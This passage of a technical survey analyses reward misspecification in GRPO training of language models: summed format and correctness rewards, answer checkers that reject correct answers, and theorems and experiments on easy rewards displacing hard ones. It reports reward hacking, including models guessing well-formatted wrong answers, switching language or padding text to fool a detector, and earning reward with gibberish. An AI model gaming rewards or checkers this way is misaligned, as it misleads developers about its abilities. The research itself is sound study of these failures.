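Under both views, a correct, well-formatted response is worth the most. They differ over whether a wrong answer in good format is worth more than one in bad format. For someone who wants the answer to a math problem, good format seems to add nothing to a wrong answer. It might add a little for a developer, because DeepSeek wanted thinking tags partly for later analysis, and neatly separated reasoning is also useful for studying mistakes. But that justifies a small value at most, so for ordinary question answering, over-crediting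 wrong answers is an error on almost any reasonable view. Under-crediting is harder to judge, because it depends on whether anything downstream needs the missing piece of format.

### What kind of misspecification this is

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxies into three types, which they explain with traffic control:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy and the true reward contain the same goals but weigh them differently. A city wants short commutes and low emissions, and the proxy gives emissions too little weight.
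- **Wrong ontology:** the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, such as speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

Misweighting best describes the problem with rewarding correctness and format together, as long as format has some true value. The developer wants both but has weighted them badly. A rule that scores a correct answer with a missing tag below a wrong answer with perfect tags is an extreme case.

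If format has no true value, the proxy contains a goal that the true reward lacks. Pan and colleagues classify such cases as ontological, though one could also call them misweighting with a true weight of zero. For example, one of their ontological proxies, for an Atari game, penalizes shooting, which the true reward does not.

Wrong scope describes a different fault, in which the answer checker reads only the text between two tags. Correctness is the right thing to measure, but the checker measures it over only part of the response.

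The distinction may matter in practice. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. Five of the proxies led to a lower true reward: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with the wrong scope. If the pattern held for language models, a badly chosen format weight would be among the milder faults. But nine proxies are few, and none involved a language model.

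One source of misassigned credit doesn't fit any of the types. Suppose format really is worth a thousandth as much as correctness, and the developer sets its weight to exactly 0.001, so the reward is perfectly specified. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO still penalises bad format as heavily as if the weight were 1. The error arises when GRPO converts rewards into advantages, so specifying the reward more carefully would not remove it.

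### Treating a means as an end

If format is only a means, rewarding it directly treats it as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous under certain conditions. In their example, an agent moves through three states in a cycle:

- The common state pays 0, and the agent leaves it only rarely, even when it tries to.
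- The instrumental state pays −1. The agent must pass through it to reach the goal, but it can also stay there.
- The goal pays a large reward M and then sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer values the instrumental state as a step toward the goal and sets its reward to 5 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full cycle gives about 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state gives 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

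Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any proxy that mixes at least a fixed share of a state's future value into its immediate reward, if the goal is valuable enough and the common state takes long enough to leave. They identify two conditions behind the result. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and some states that lead to reward must be easy to visit often while giving well below average reward themselves. They note that the theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect the problem to be wider. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key because the function rewarded it for getting that far.

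Rewarding correctness and format together meets these conditions only in part. As in the example, one reward is rare and the other is always available, because the model seldom solves hard problems but can format every response well. But a response normally earns the format reward only once, and earning it doesn't prevent the model from also solving the problem, whereas the agent in the example has to choose between the means and the end. Also, putting an answer in a box helps the grader check it but doesn't help the model find it.

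The result would apply more directly to a search agent rewarded for every well-formed query. Each query would be a real step toward the answer, and the agent could repeat it as often as its limits allowed. A developer would still have good reason to consider such a reward, because rewarding intermediate steps can greatly speed up learning when final successes are rare.

### Flawed checks and random errors

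Some apparent format hacking happens simply because the format score itself is wrong, giving credit to responses that the developers would reject on sight. Tang and colleagues' first tag rule was loose enough to accept garbled text after the answer, and the early rules in Xie and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments accepted filler in place of reasoning.

Making the checks more accurate doesn't fix misassigned credit. If a response gives 112 for 17 × 6 between perfect tags, the checks correctly score it as well formatted and wrong. The problem arises only when the program adds the scores or GRPO compares the totals. A useful test is whether the problem would remain if every checker were flawless. Misassigned credit can also occur alongside a faulty check. Under Xie and colleagues' early rules, a wrong guess with filler reasoning earned format points, and a wrong answer with an honest attempt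 at reasoning would have earned them too.

Tang and colleagues say that their model exploited the loose rule, but the reward stayed flat, so the garbled text apparently earned nothing extra. The responses may have grown because the first stage of training summed the update over all tokens without dividing by response length, which they found encourages longer responses. The loose format rule may merely have failed to stop this growth.

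Random grading errors are different again. Suppose a checker rejects a fraction a of correct answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones, purely by chance. A policy's average score is then

b + (1 − a − b) × (share of correct answers)

If a and b add up to less than 1, a higher share of correct answers always means a higher average noisy score. The noisy and true scores therefore rank all policies identically, which makes the pair unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Noise still sends individual updates in the wrong direction and slows learning.

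This holds only if the errors are unrelated to anything the policy can change. If a checker rejects correct answers whenever a tag is missing, its errors depend on the tag, which the policy controls. The errors of a language model judge can also depend on what the policy writes. Mao and colleagues warn that a weaker judge may accept very long wrong answers as correct, which rewards the policy for writing longer ones.

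## Correct answers rejected for their form

A checker can mark a correct answer wrong because of how it is written, so under-crediting can begin before a training program combines any rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring and found that most errors by rule-based answer checkers are false negatives (rejected correct answers) rather than false positives (accepted wrong answers).

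In mathematics, rule-based checkers have a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of about 0.99 or higher. Their average recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted) is only 0.86 to 0.93, so on average 7% to 14% of correct answers receive no reward.

### How many correct answers are lost

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the recall figures in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four math training sets, collected responses from several language models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. Two people independently labeled 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The researchers then ran three widely used checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model. Average recall was 0.86 for the checker that mostly compares strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the two that parse mathematical notation.

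Recall was lower on harder material, ranging from 0.78 to 0.88 on the most difficult of the four sets and from 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. Two of the three checkers rejected more correct science answers than they accepted. Recall also fell when stronger models gave the answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions only a strong model can solve tend to have complicated answers, which are harder to compare. If so, a checker that works well early in training may reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

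For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four responses to each of about 250,000 math problems and examined 226,000 responses that a common rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both classified 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, as correct. A manual review of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake.

But 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. The checker accepted at most about 775,000 of the roughly one million responses, so the 87,000 correct answers it rejected are at least a tenth of all correct answers. This is consistent with the recall figures from Huang and colleagues.

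Xu and colleagues counted only responses that put an answer in a box, as the prompt required. This excluded correct answers without a box, so their count understates the total loss for a model that often omits it.

### What the checkers trip over

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested the checkers on rewrites of about 5,000 reference answers, without using any model responses. The rewrites make changes that cannot affect an answer's meaning, such as adding a space or a final period, so every rejection is an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the kinds of answer each is meant to handle.

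Two of the four configurations use the same software library with different settings. One accepted 53.8% of the answers and the other 79.9%, and they disagreed on half of them. A correct answer can therefore go unrewarded because of a setting that papers rarely report.

Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, the checker would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period. Another configuration returned no result for 12.7% of correct answers and accepted the rest. A training program that scores a crash as 0 would penalize those 12.7% too.

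Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models write them, so the 53.8% doesn't predict how many correct answers would be rejected in a real training run. In the real responses that Xu and colleagues studied, the most common cause of rejection was a difference in wording, such as "odd" when the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants". Formatting came second and notation third, such as writing a range as k < −5 rather than as the interval (−∞, −5). They also list rounding, such as 1.3% for 1.27%, which a strict teacher might mark wrong.

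### How much of the signal is left

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a single number, J, to describe how much a checker's scores still say about correctness:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

These are the error rates b and a from the earlier formula for a noisy checker, so J is the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which leaves this difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation s, so the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is J/s. A perfect checker has a J of 1. When J is 0, correct and wrong responses get the same average reward and training favors neither. When J is negative, training favors wrong answers. Rule-based math checkers accept very few wrong answers, so their J is close to their recall.

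A missing format can lower J much further. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly and formats 30% of its responses properly, and the two are independent. The checker gives 1 point only for a correct answer in the right format.

- The visible success rate is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.
- The chance that a group of eight contains no visible success is 0.94⁸, or 61%.
- If the checker could read every answer, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%.

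If the checker credits none of the eight responses in a group, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. In 44% of all groups (the difference between 61% and 17%), this happens even though at least one response is correct. When the checker credits exactly one response, that response gets an advantage of +2.47 and the other seven get −0.35 each, even if some of them are correct.

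The false negative rate in this example is 70%, so J is 0.3. That alone would cut the signal to 30% of its strength with a checker that reads every answer, but dividing by the standard deviation makes up part of the loss. In a very large group, s would fall from 0.4 to about 0.24, and J/s from 2.5 to about 1.3, so the signal would be about half as strong.

Rad and colleagues analyze a simplified version of GRPO in which the checker makes random errors. They conclude that, as long as J is above 0, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. False negatives especially slow the last stretch. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with false negatives it shrinks only as 1/t. The difference again comes from the standard deviation, s. When almost every answer is correct, a perfect checker gives almost every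 response the same reward, so s is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. Random rejections keep the rewards varied, so s doesn't become tiny and learning doesn't speed up in this way.

Real training runs are finite, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment scored 20.8 with accurate rewards, but 16.0 when J was 0.3 and most of the errors were false negatives.

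### Errors that the policy can learn to avoid

A missing box is a systematic error, and training reduces it. A correct answer in a box always gets its point, so boxes become more common along with correct answers. Once the model in the example formats 95% of its responses, its visible success rate is 19%. The share of groups with no visible success is also 19%, close to the 17% for a checker that reads every answer, boxed or not. J has risen from 0.3 to 0.95 without any change to the checker.

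How soon this happens depends on how hard the problems are. If the model solved only 1% of them and still formatted 30% of its responses properly, about 2% of groups would contain a correct answer in the required format. The model would learn neither the format nor the math from the other groups. Training on hard problems from the start could therefore leave a model's responses badly formatted for a long time.

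In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy can learn despite such errors. They trained two base models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and made the checker reject some correct answers. In two runs, it rejected them at random. In another, it rejected correct responses that contained a displayed formula, meaning one set on its own line in LaTeX, and in a fourth, it rejected correct responses that did not. The table gives percentage accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps.

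| Correct answers that the checker rejects | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 20%, at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| 50%, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Those with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Those without a displayed formula | 85.1 | 84.6 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that false negatives delay training but have little effect on final performance. That fits Qwen, which finished every run within 1.5 points of its result with the accurate checker. It fits OLMo less well, since OLMo ended almost 9 points lower when the checker required displayed formulas and 13.5 points lower when it rejected half of the correct answers at random. OLMo might have caught up if it had trained for more than 500 steps.

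Banning displayed formulas lowered OLMo's score by only half a point, even though they were the most common formatting pattern in training with an accurate checker. The model could write its steps another way. Surprisingly, requiring such a common pattern did more harm than banning it.

In the most extreme run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The false negative rate started close to 100%, but both models found undesirable ways to earn rewards, and their accuracy then recovered. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misclassify them.

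A model could learn to avoid these errors because the same rule applied to every question. Notation mismatches with the reference answer are less likely to go away on their own, because no single habit avoids every rejection. Huang and colleagues describe a checker that rejected a correct response of 45° because the reference was π/4, but on another question the reference might be in degrees. In the training runs that Xu and colleagues examined, false negatives made up around 20% of responses at every step.

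### Strict boxing and lasting harm

*SimpleRL-Zoo* shows that a format requirement can do more than delay training. The team trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO on school and competition math. They compared scoring correctness alone with strict boxing, the rule described earlier that gives −1 to any response in the wrong format, such as one without a boxed answer.

In the main runs, which rewarded only correctness, Llama's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 and Qwen's from 40.3 to 55.2. Under strict boxing, Llama's responses quickly grew longer while its accuracy did not improve, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen mostly followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

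The team argues that penalizing correct attempts discouraged exploration. This makes sense for Llama, which was poor at following the format, but less for Qwen, which nearly always boxed its answers and so had few correct ones penalized. Qwen's decline may have had more to do with length. A long response that is cut off before its boxed answer scores −1, while a short wrong guess in a box scores 0, so the rule could have favored short reasoning. The experiment did not test this.

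The strict rule was also harsher than the checkers in the Egashira experiments, which gave a rejected correct answer the same 0 as a wrong one. Strict boxing ranks a rejected correct answer below a wrong one, so the comparison mixes under-crediting with rewards for wrong answers and can't show how much damage the rejections did by themselves. The models and tasks also differ, but together the two studies suggest that failing to reward correct answers is often tolerable and that ranking them below wrong ones is more dangerous.

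### Accuracy gains that come from formatting

Rejecting correct answers for their format also distorts the scores that researchers report. The model in the earlier example solves 20% of problems, but a checker that requires the format measures 6%. If training taught the model only the format, its measured accuracy would rise to 20% with no improvement in math. If training also raised its true accuracy to 50%, the reported gain would be 44 points, 14 of them from formatting.

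To separate gains from formatting from other gains, researchers can train another copy of the model on the format reward alone and measure how much its score rises. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report this baseline along with a run on random rewards, because a reward with no information in it can also raise scores. They cite an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. A 20-point gain from a format-only run on this model would therefore not necessarily be due to formatting.

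Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. GRPO's clipping rule may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code and possibly boxing answers. The model may also have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on a newer competition set, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

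A low starting score can be misleading for other reasons too. Before any training, Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model solved 20.6% of the sums at the sampling temperature used in training and 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes the output less random. That increase is half of the improvement that training with an accurate checker appeared to produce. For OLMo, lowering the temperature accounted for only about a sixth of the improvement. This part of the gain reflects steadier output, which could mean better formatting, fewer arithmetic mistakes or both.

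Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement from training. A model that can solve a problem but often leaves out the box around its answer should eventually produce a correct, boxed answer if it has enough tries. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tested Mistral-Small-24B before and after training, with up to 128 tries per problem. On difficult competition problems, the trained model still solved 13 to 30 percentage points more than the untrained one. Better formatting alone could explain a gap that large only if the untrained model almost never produced a readable answer to those problems.

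### Repairing the checker

The easiest fix is to clean up an answer before comparing it with the reference. Xin's results suggest that ignoring final periods and stray spaces would remove most of one configuration's errors. Accepting answers that are only close to the reference is riskier. One checker in Xin's test allowed small relative differences, so it accepted every wrong answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

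A more flexible approach uses a language model to review only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. When Huang and colleagues tried this with a small general-purpose model, average recall on the four math sets rose from 0.93 to 0.96, while precision fell from about 0.995 to 0.98. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the combined checker raised its best average score on six math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and took 25.7% more time.

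Checking rejected answers a second time can also let wrong ones through, and more accurate reviewers did not always give better results. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model for checking, it did better on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training steps the policy began earning rewards with gibberish or a single bracket.

A developer can also review only a sample of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of these answers to a small language model, estimates the false negative rate from the results, and adjusts the training updates to compensate. In a test with format-dependent false negatives, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With errors from real checkers, it raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

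Xu and colleagues found that early in training, the rule-based checker accepted no response to about half of the questions, whereas the share was 35% when language models judged the responses. The team then built TinyV, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, to review the checker's rejections. It outputs only "True" or "False" and adds about 6% to training time. Adding TinyV to the checker raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.82 to 54.46.

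Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The score on it rose from 58.64 to 68.68, while the average of the other three benchmarks rose only from 49.54 to 49.72. Xu and colleagues had also chosen training questions on which the rule-based checker made mistakes. TinyV therefore seems most useful for answers that can be written in many ways, and much less useful for plain numbers. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

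TinyV also receives only what the rule-based checker extracts from the box, so it can't recover a correct answer written outside the box unless the developer improves the extraction step too.

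## Why an easy reward can displace a hard one

Rejecting correct answers mostly slows training. Paying for wrong ones is more dangerous, because it gives the policy a second way to earn reward. If the second way is easier, training can make the policy better at it and worse at the task. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Good format is easier to earn than a correct answer.
2. The sum pays the same for either.
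3. The update depends only on the sum.
4. Training makes well-paid responses more common, so the policy samples fewer correct ones, and the correctness reward has less and less to work on.

Format therefore displaces correctness, even if both checkers are perfect. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They call a tie between different reward profiles "profile aliasing" and the self-reinforcing loss of the harder reward "shortcut lock-in".

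### Testing the premises

The first premise is well supported. In a small open experiment on grade-school math, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained on a format reward alone, and its share of well-formatted responses rose from 44% to 97% in 20 steps. In a second run that rewarded accuracy alone, the accuracy score rose only from 38% to 47% over the same number of steps. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *PrAg-PO* that they could teach a format just by counting tags. They left out a check on tag order because the models learned the order without it.

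But an easy reward does no harm just by being easy. A policy could learn the tags and go on solving problems as before.

When the two rewards are summed with equal weight, the second premise holds only for responses that earn one reward and miss the other. A correct, well-formatted response earns twice as much as a response that is only one of the two. The premise is stronger when there are several easy rewards. If correctness, format and length are each worth 1 point, a wrong answer with the right format and length gets 2 points, one more than a correct answer with neither.

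The third premise is true of GRPO, but it can favor correctness. When every response in a group has perfect tags, as happens once the policy has mastered the format, the format points cancel out and correctness alone determines the advantages.

The fourth premise depends on what happens when a policy that has learned to guess produces a correct response. For example, a group of eight responses might contain seven short wrong guesses and one careful, correct solution.

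- If the easy reward is for tags, and the careful solution has them, it scores 2 and the guesses score 1. Its advantage is +2.47, a strong push back toward solving problems.
- If the easy reward is for staying under 200 tokens, and the careful solution is longer than that, all eight responses score 1. Every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from its one good response.
- If one of the seven short guesses happens to be right in the second case, that guess scores 2, and the careful solution gets −0.35.

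The policy can therefore sample the right behavior and still not learn it when the easy reward is for brevity, but it can usually learn it when the easy reward is for format. The four premises omit the most important condition, that solving the problem tends to make the response lose its easy reward.

### A model in which the easy reward always wins

Li and colleagues build that conflict into their simplified model. It has the two useful kinds of response described earlier, the safe response and the serious attempt, plus a null response that earns nothing. The policy is a list of three probabilities, one for each kind. The table shows how often each kind of response gets each result.

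| Response | Both rewards | Easy reward only | Correctness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Serious | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ is low when the problem is hard.

Let f(1,0) be the combined reward for a response that is correct but misses the easy reward, and so on for the other profiles. The theorem covers any rule that meets three conditions:

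- It is symmetric, so f(1,0) = f(0,1).
- Earning one reward pays more than earning none.
- Earning both pays at least as much as earning one.

The plain sum meets all three. Under any such rule, the average reward of the safe response exceeds that of the serious attempt by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

The formula follows from the table. With probability η, both kinds of response earn both rewards, so there is no difference between them. With probability 1 − η, the safe response always earns one reward, while the serious attempt earns one only with probability ρ. The whole difference therefore comes from serious attempts that earn neither reward.

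If the two rewards are simply added, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a serious attempt is correct 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 91% of the time and earns the easy reward 10% of the time, so it averages 1.01. The safe response is correct only 10% of the time but always earns the easy reward, so it averages 1.10, which is 0.09 more than the serious attempt. On harder problems, with ρ = 0.3, the serious attempt averages 0.47 and the safe response's advantage grows to 0.63.

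According to the theorem, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the safe response toward 1 from any nonzero starting probabilities. Li and colleagues computed how the probabilities change for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, starting from 50% null responses, 45% serious attempts and 5% safe ones. Serious attempts became more common at first, but the safe response then overtook them and passed 99% after 10,235 updates. If the true value of a correct answer is 0.9 and that of the easy quality is 0.1, a policy of serious attempts is worth 0.83 and the final policy 0.19.

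The proof has three main steps:

1. If the other rewards in a group stay fixed, a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises.
2. Now let a safe response and a serious attempt share the same luck, so that both earn both rewards or neither does. The safe response never scores lower than the serious attempt, and it sometimes scores higher. By step 1, its average advantage is higher too, whatever the rest of the group looks like. The null response has the lowest average advantage of the three.
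3. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the average advantages add up to zero. The null response's must therefore be negative, and it dies out. With two kinds of response left, the higher average advantage is positive and the lower one is negative, so the serious attempt dies out as well.

The serious attempts rise early because of a complication in the third step. An update moves each kind of response in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so a common response can grow relative to a rare one with a higher advantage. Li and colleagues need a longer argument to show that this effect never lasts.

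Training favors the safe response because it has the higher average reward. The cancellation of weights described earlier is not the cause, because the same proof works for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### What the theorem assumes

The gap vanishes if η or ρ equals 1. When η = 1, every response of either kind earns both rewards. When ρ = 1, a serious attempt always earns at least one of them. In either case, the two kinds have the same average, and whichever was more common at the start becomes dominant.

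Close to those limits, the takeover can be extremely slow. It took about a million updates with η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a starting mix of 80% null responses, 19% serious attempts and 1% safe ones. The theorem describes the outcome of unlimited training, and a real run may stop long before reaching it.

The proof also uses the average update at every step, so it leaves out the effects of chance. It treats the three kinds of response as separate entries in a table, whereas training a language model on one response changes the probability of many similar ones.

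A more important simplification is that the theorem treats η and ρ as constants. The policy can choose between kinds of response, but it can't get better at any of them. A real model can learn to solve problems in fewer words or to close its tags every time. Developers hope to get this kind of improvement from training, and either change would raise η.

One entry in the table assumes that a serious attempt that fails always earns neither reward. This is especially unrealistic for format rewards, because it means a careful solution with an arithmetic slip would always have broken tags too. The assumption suits brevity rewards better, because a long solution is long whether or not it is right.

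A looser comparison drops this assumption. Under a plain sum of the two rewards, serious attempts have the higher average if their lead in accuracy is bigger than their deficit in the easy reward. In the model from Li and colleagues, the lead is (1 − η)ρ and the deficit is 1 − η, so serious attempts can never have the higher average. They easily can when the easy reward is for formatting tags. Suppose serious attempts are correct 40% of the time and well formatted 90% of the time, while guesses are correct 5% of the time and always well formatted. The serious attempts average 1.30 and the guesses 1.05. If only half of the serious attempts were well formatted, they would average 0.90 and the guesses would lead, at least until the model learned to close its tags.

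### Runs in which correctness lost

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen and Llama models for 500 steps on correctness plus one easy reward, weighted equally. In math, the easy reward was for a response under 200 tokens or for a negative answer. In programming, it was for a program that ran in under 60 milliseconds or under 3 milliseconds. The table shows pass@4, the share of new problems that a model solves at least once in four tries. The Llama and Qwen models used different sets of math problems.

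| Easy reward | Model | Before training | Correctness only | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.081 |
| Negative answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.075 |
| Under 60 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
| Under 60 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
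| Under 3 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Under 3 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

Every model did far worse when trained on the sum of the format and correctness rewards than on correctness alone. The clearest cases are the two Llama models, which could already solve more than 80% of their problems within four tries but ended at about 8%, giving negative answers almost every time.

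Two of the easy rewards almost always conflict with correctness. Only about 5% of the Qwen models' math problems have a negative answer, and no correct program in the test finished within 3 milliseconds. Such rewards are more like grader bugs than something a developer would choose. Rewards for brevity and speed are more realistic, since short correct solutions and fast correct programs exist.

One of the brevity problems is to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on correctness used 205 tokens, just over the limit for the brevity reward, and correctly answered 4. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote eight tokens and put an incorrect answer, 1, in the answer box.

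The model generally guessed like this, with responses that averaged nine tokens and were correct 11.9% of the time. The correctness-only model got 31.0% right, but only 11.4% of its responses were short. The summed reward averages 1.12 points for the guessing model and 0.42 for the correctness-only model, so here the reward itself is higher for the worse policy.

These runs also support the fourth premise. Allowing four tries raised the guesser's score only from 0.119 to 0.138, but raised the correctness-only model's from 0.310 to 0.481. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time produces groups with little contrast to learn from.

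In the brevity runs on Qwen, however, the summed reward kept the models from reaching the accuracy that correctness-only training reached, whereas in the Llama and programming runs it reduced accuracy the models already had. The untrained Qwen models were right on a single try only 6.8% and 4.9% of the time, less often than the models that guessed. Their responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut off many of their solutions.

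Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an equal-weight sum of rewards for correctness, format and length, each worth up to 1 point. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The two easy rewards, format and length, rose from a combined 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and the most common outcome was a wrong answer with full marks for format and length.

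The length reward in this experiment was the same for any response up to 2,800 tokens, then fell to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped. The conflict came from that limit, because a response that runs into it loses the length reward and, with its tags left unclosed, the format reward too. A quick wrong answer avoids both losses. After training, the average format and length scores were 94.4 and 94.2 out of 100, so the model was being rewarded twice for almost the same thing.

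Accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, which is consistent with the model no longer reasoning at length. It dropped from 86.4% to 72.0% on MATH-500 and from 26.0% to 6.8% on AIME. Total reward on AIME more than tripled over the same training, from 0.61 to 1.94, so this is reward hacking in the formal sense. Yuan and colleagues didn't run the natural comparison, training on correctness alone. But accuracy rose in a run with adaptive weights and otherwise the same settings, so the fixed sum is a likely cause.

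They saw a milder version when they rewarded correctness and citation quality. On a set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B's citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7, but its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one response from these experiments, the answer was Rob Davies, and the model cited the document that contained it but described a government department and never gave his name. On a second set of questions, both of Llama's scores rose.

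In a third case, from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on a reward that summed five terms. One measured how much the answer overlapped with the reference, and another rewarded words that appeared in the retrieved text. The other three penalized the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed searches. At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers matched the reference exactly. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%.

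The run broke down completely at step 1,302, when responses grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416. Verma takes this as proof that the reward's structure was at fault. The second breakdown suggests that the limit wasn't the cause, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of instability.

At step 1,000, the agent made about one search per question, so the penalty on searches may have taught it to stop looking too early. Verma instead writes that the agent learned to "search a lot" for easy points.

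A comparison run weakens the case against summing the rewards without a gate. When Verma rewarded only the overlap with the reference, the agent made far too many searches, and Verma stopped the collapsed run at around step 600. The run with the ungated sum lasted longer. Verma's explanation is that several different rewards rarely run out of signal at the same time. The easy rewards kept this agent training for a while, but they then lowered its accuracy.

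### Runs in which both rewards rose

None of these collapses involved format alone. The closest evidence on format comes from runs such as the one in *QuarkMedSearch*, where the format score rose while correctness stayed roughly flat. In these runs the model failed to learn the hard reward, which is considerably less serious than losing performance on it.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known model trained on the sum of the format and correctness rewards, and it did not collapse. Its reward meets all three of the theorem's conditions, yet its accuracy on AIME rose fivefold. If the theorem's other assumptions had also held and training had gone on long enough, the model would have ended up putting wrong answers in perfectly formatted tags.

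Lu and colleagues found that format rewards helped. They trained three small models, two with 13 prompt templates and one with 35. Some templates asked for thinking tags, some for a separate section that checks the work, and some for no particular layout. The reward was 0 or 1 for accuracy plus a format score from 0 to 1, usually with a quarter or a third of a point for each tag that appeared exactly once. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 45.2%, compared with 42.6% under ordinary GRPO.

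When Lu and colleagues kept the varied templates but removed the format rewards, accuracy was lower throughout, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. The model had ignored the instructions and answered every prompt in the same free style. With the format rewards, the model was still improving after 2,000 steps.

The format rewards seem to have helped by making the model follow many different layouts, so a developer with a single layout might not see the same benefit. Five of the 13 templates gave every response a full format point, which cancels when rewards are compared within a group, so correctness alone decided the advantages in nearly two-fifths of the groups. Lu and colleagues report each model's best checkpoints, so a decline late in training would not lower the scores in their tables.

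Lu and colleagues also compared ways of writing the format check. Simple scores that add up points for separate tags often worked best, and more complicated rules could reduce accuracy. One rule, meant to stop the model from rambling after it had answered, gave no format credit if more than 70 characters followed the boxed answer. It led to an early collapse. By contrast, the strict rule in *Ring-Zero* prevented runaway length. Neither result explains the other, and the models were of very different sizes.

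The small open experiment is the most direct test of a format reward, although it weighted correctness more heavily (0.7) than format (0.3). Over 100 steps, the share of well-formatted responses rose from 39% to 84%. Accuracy, judged by the last number in each response, rose from 26% to 33%. A run that rewarded accuracy alone ended at 34%, so adding the format reward made almost no difference to accuracy.

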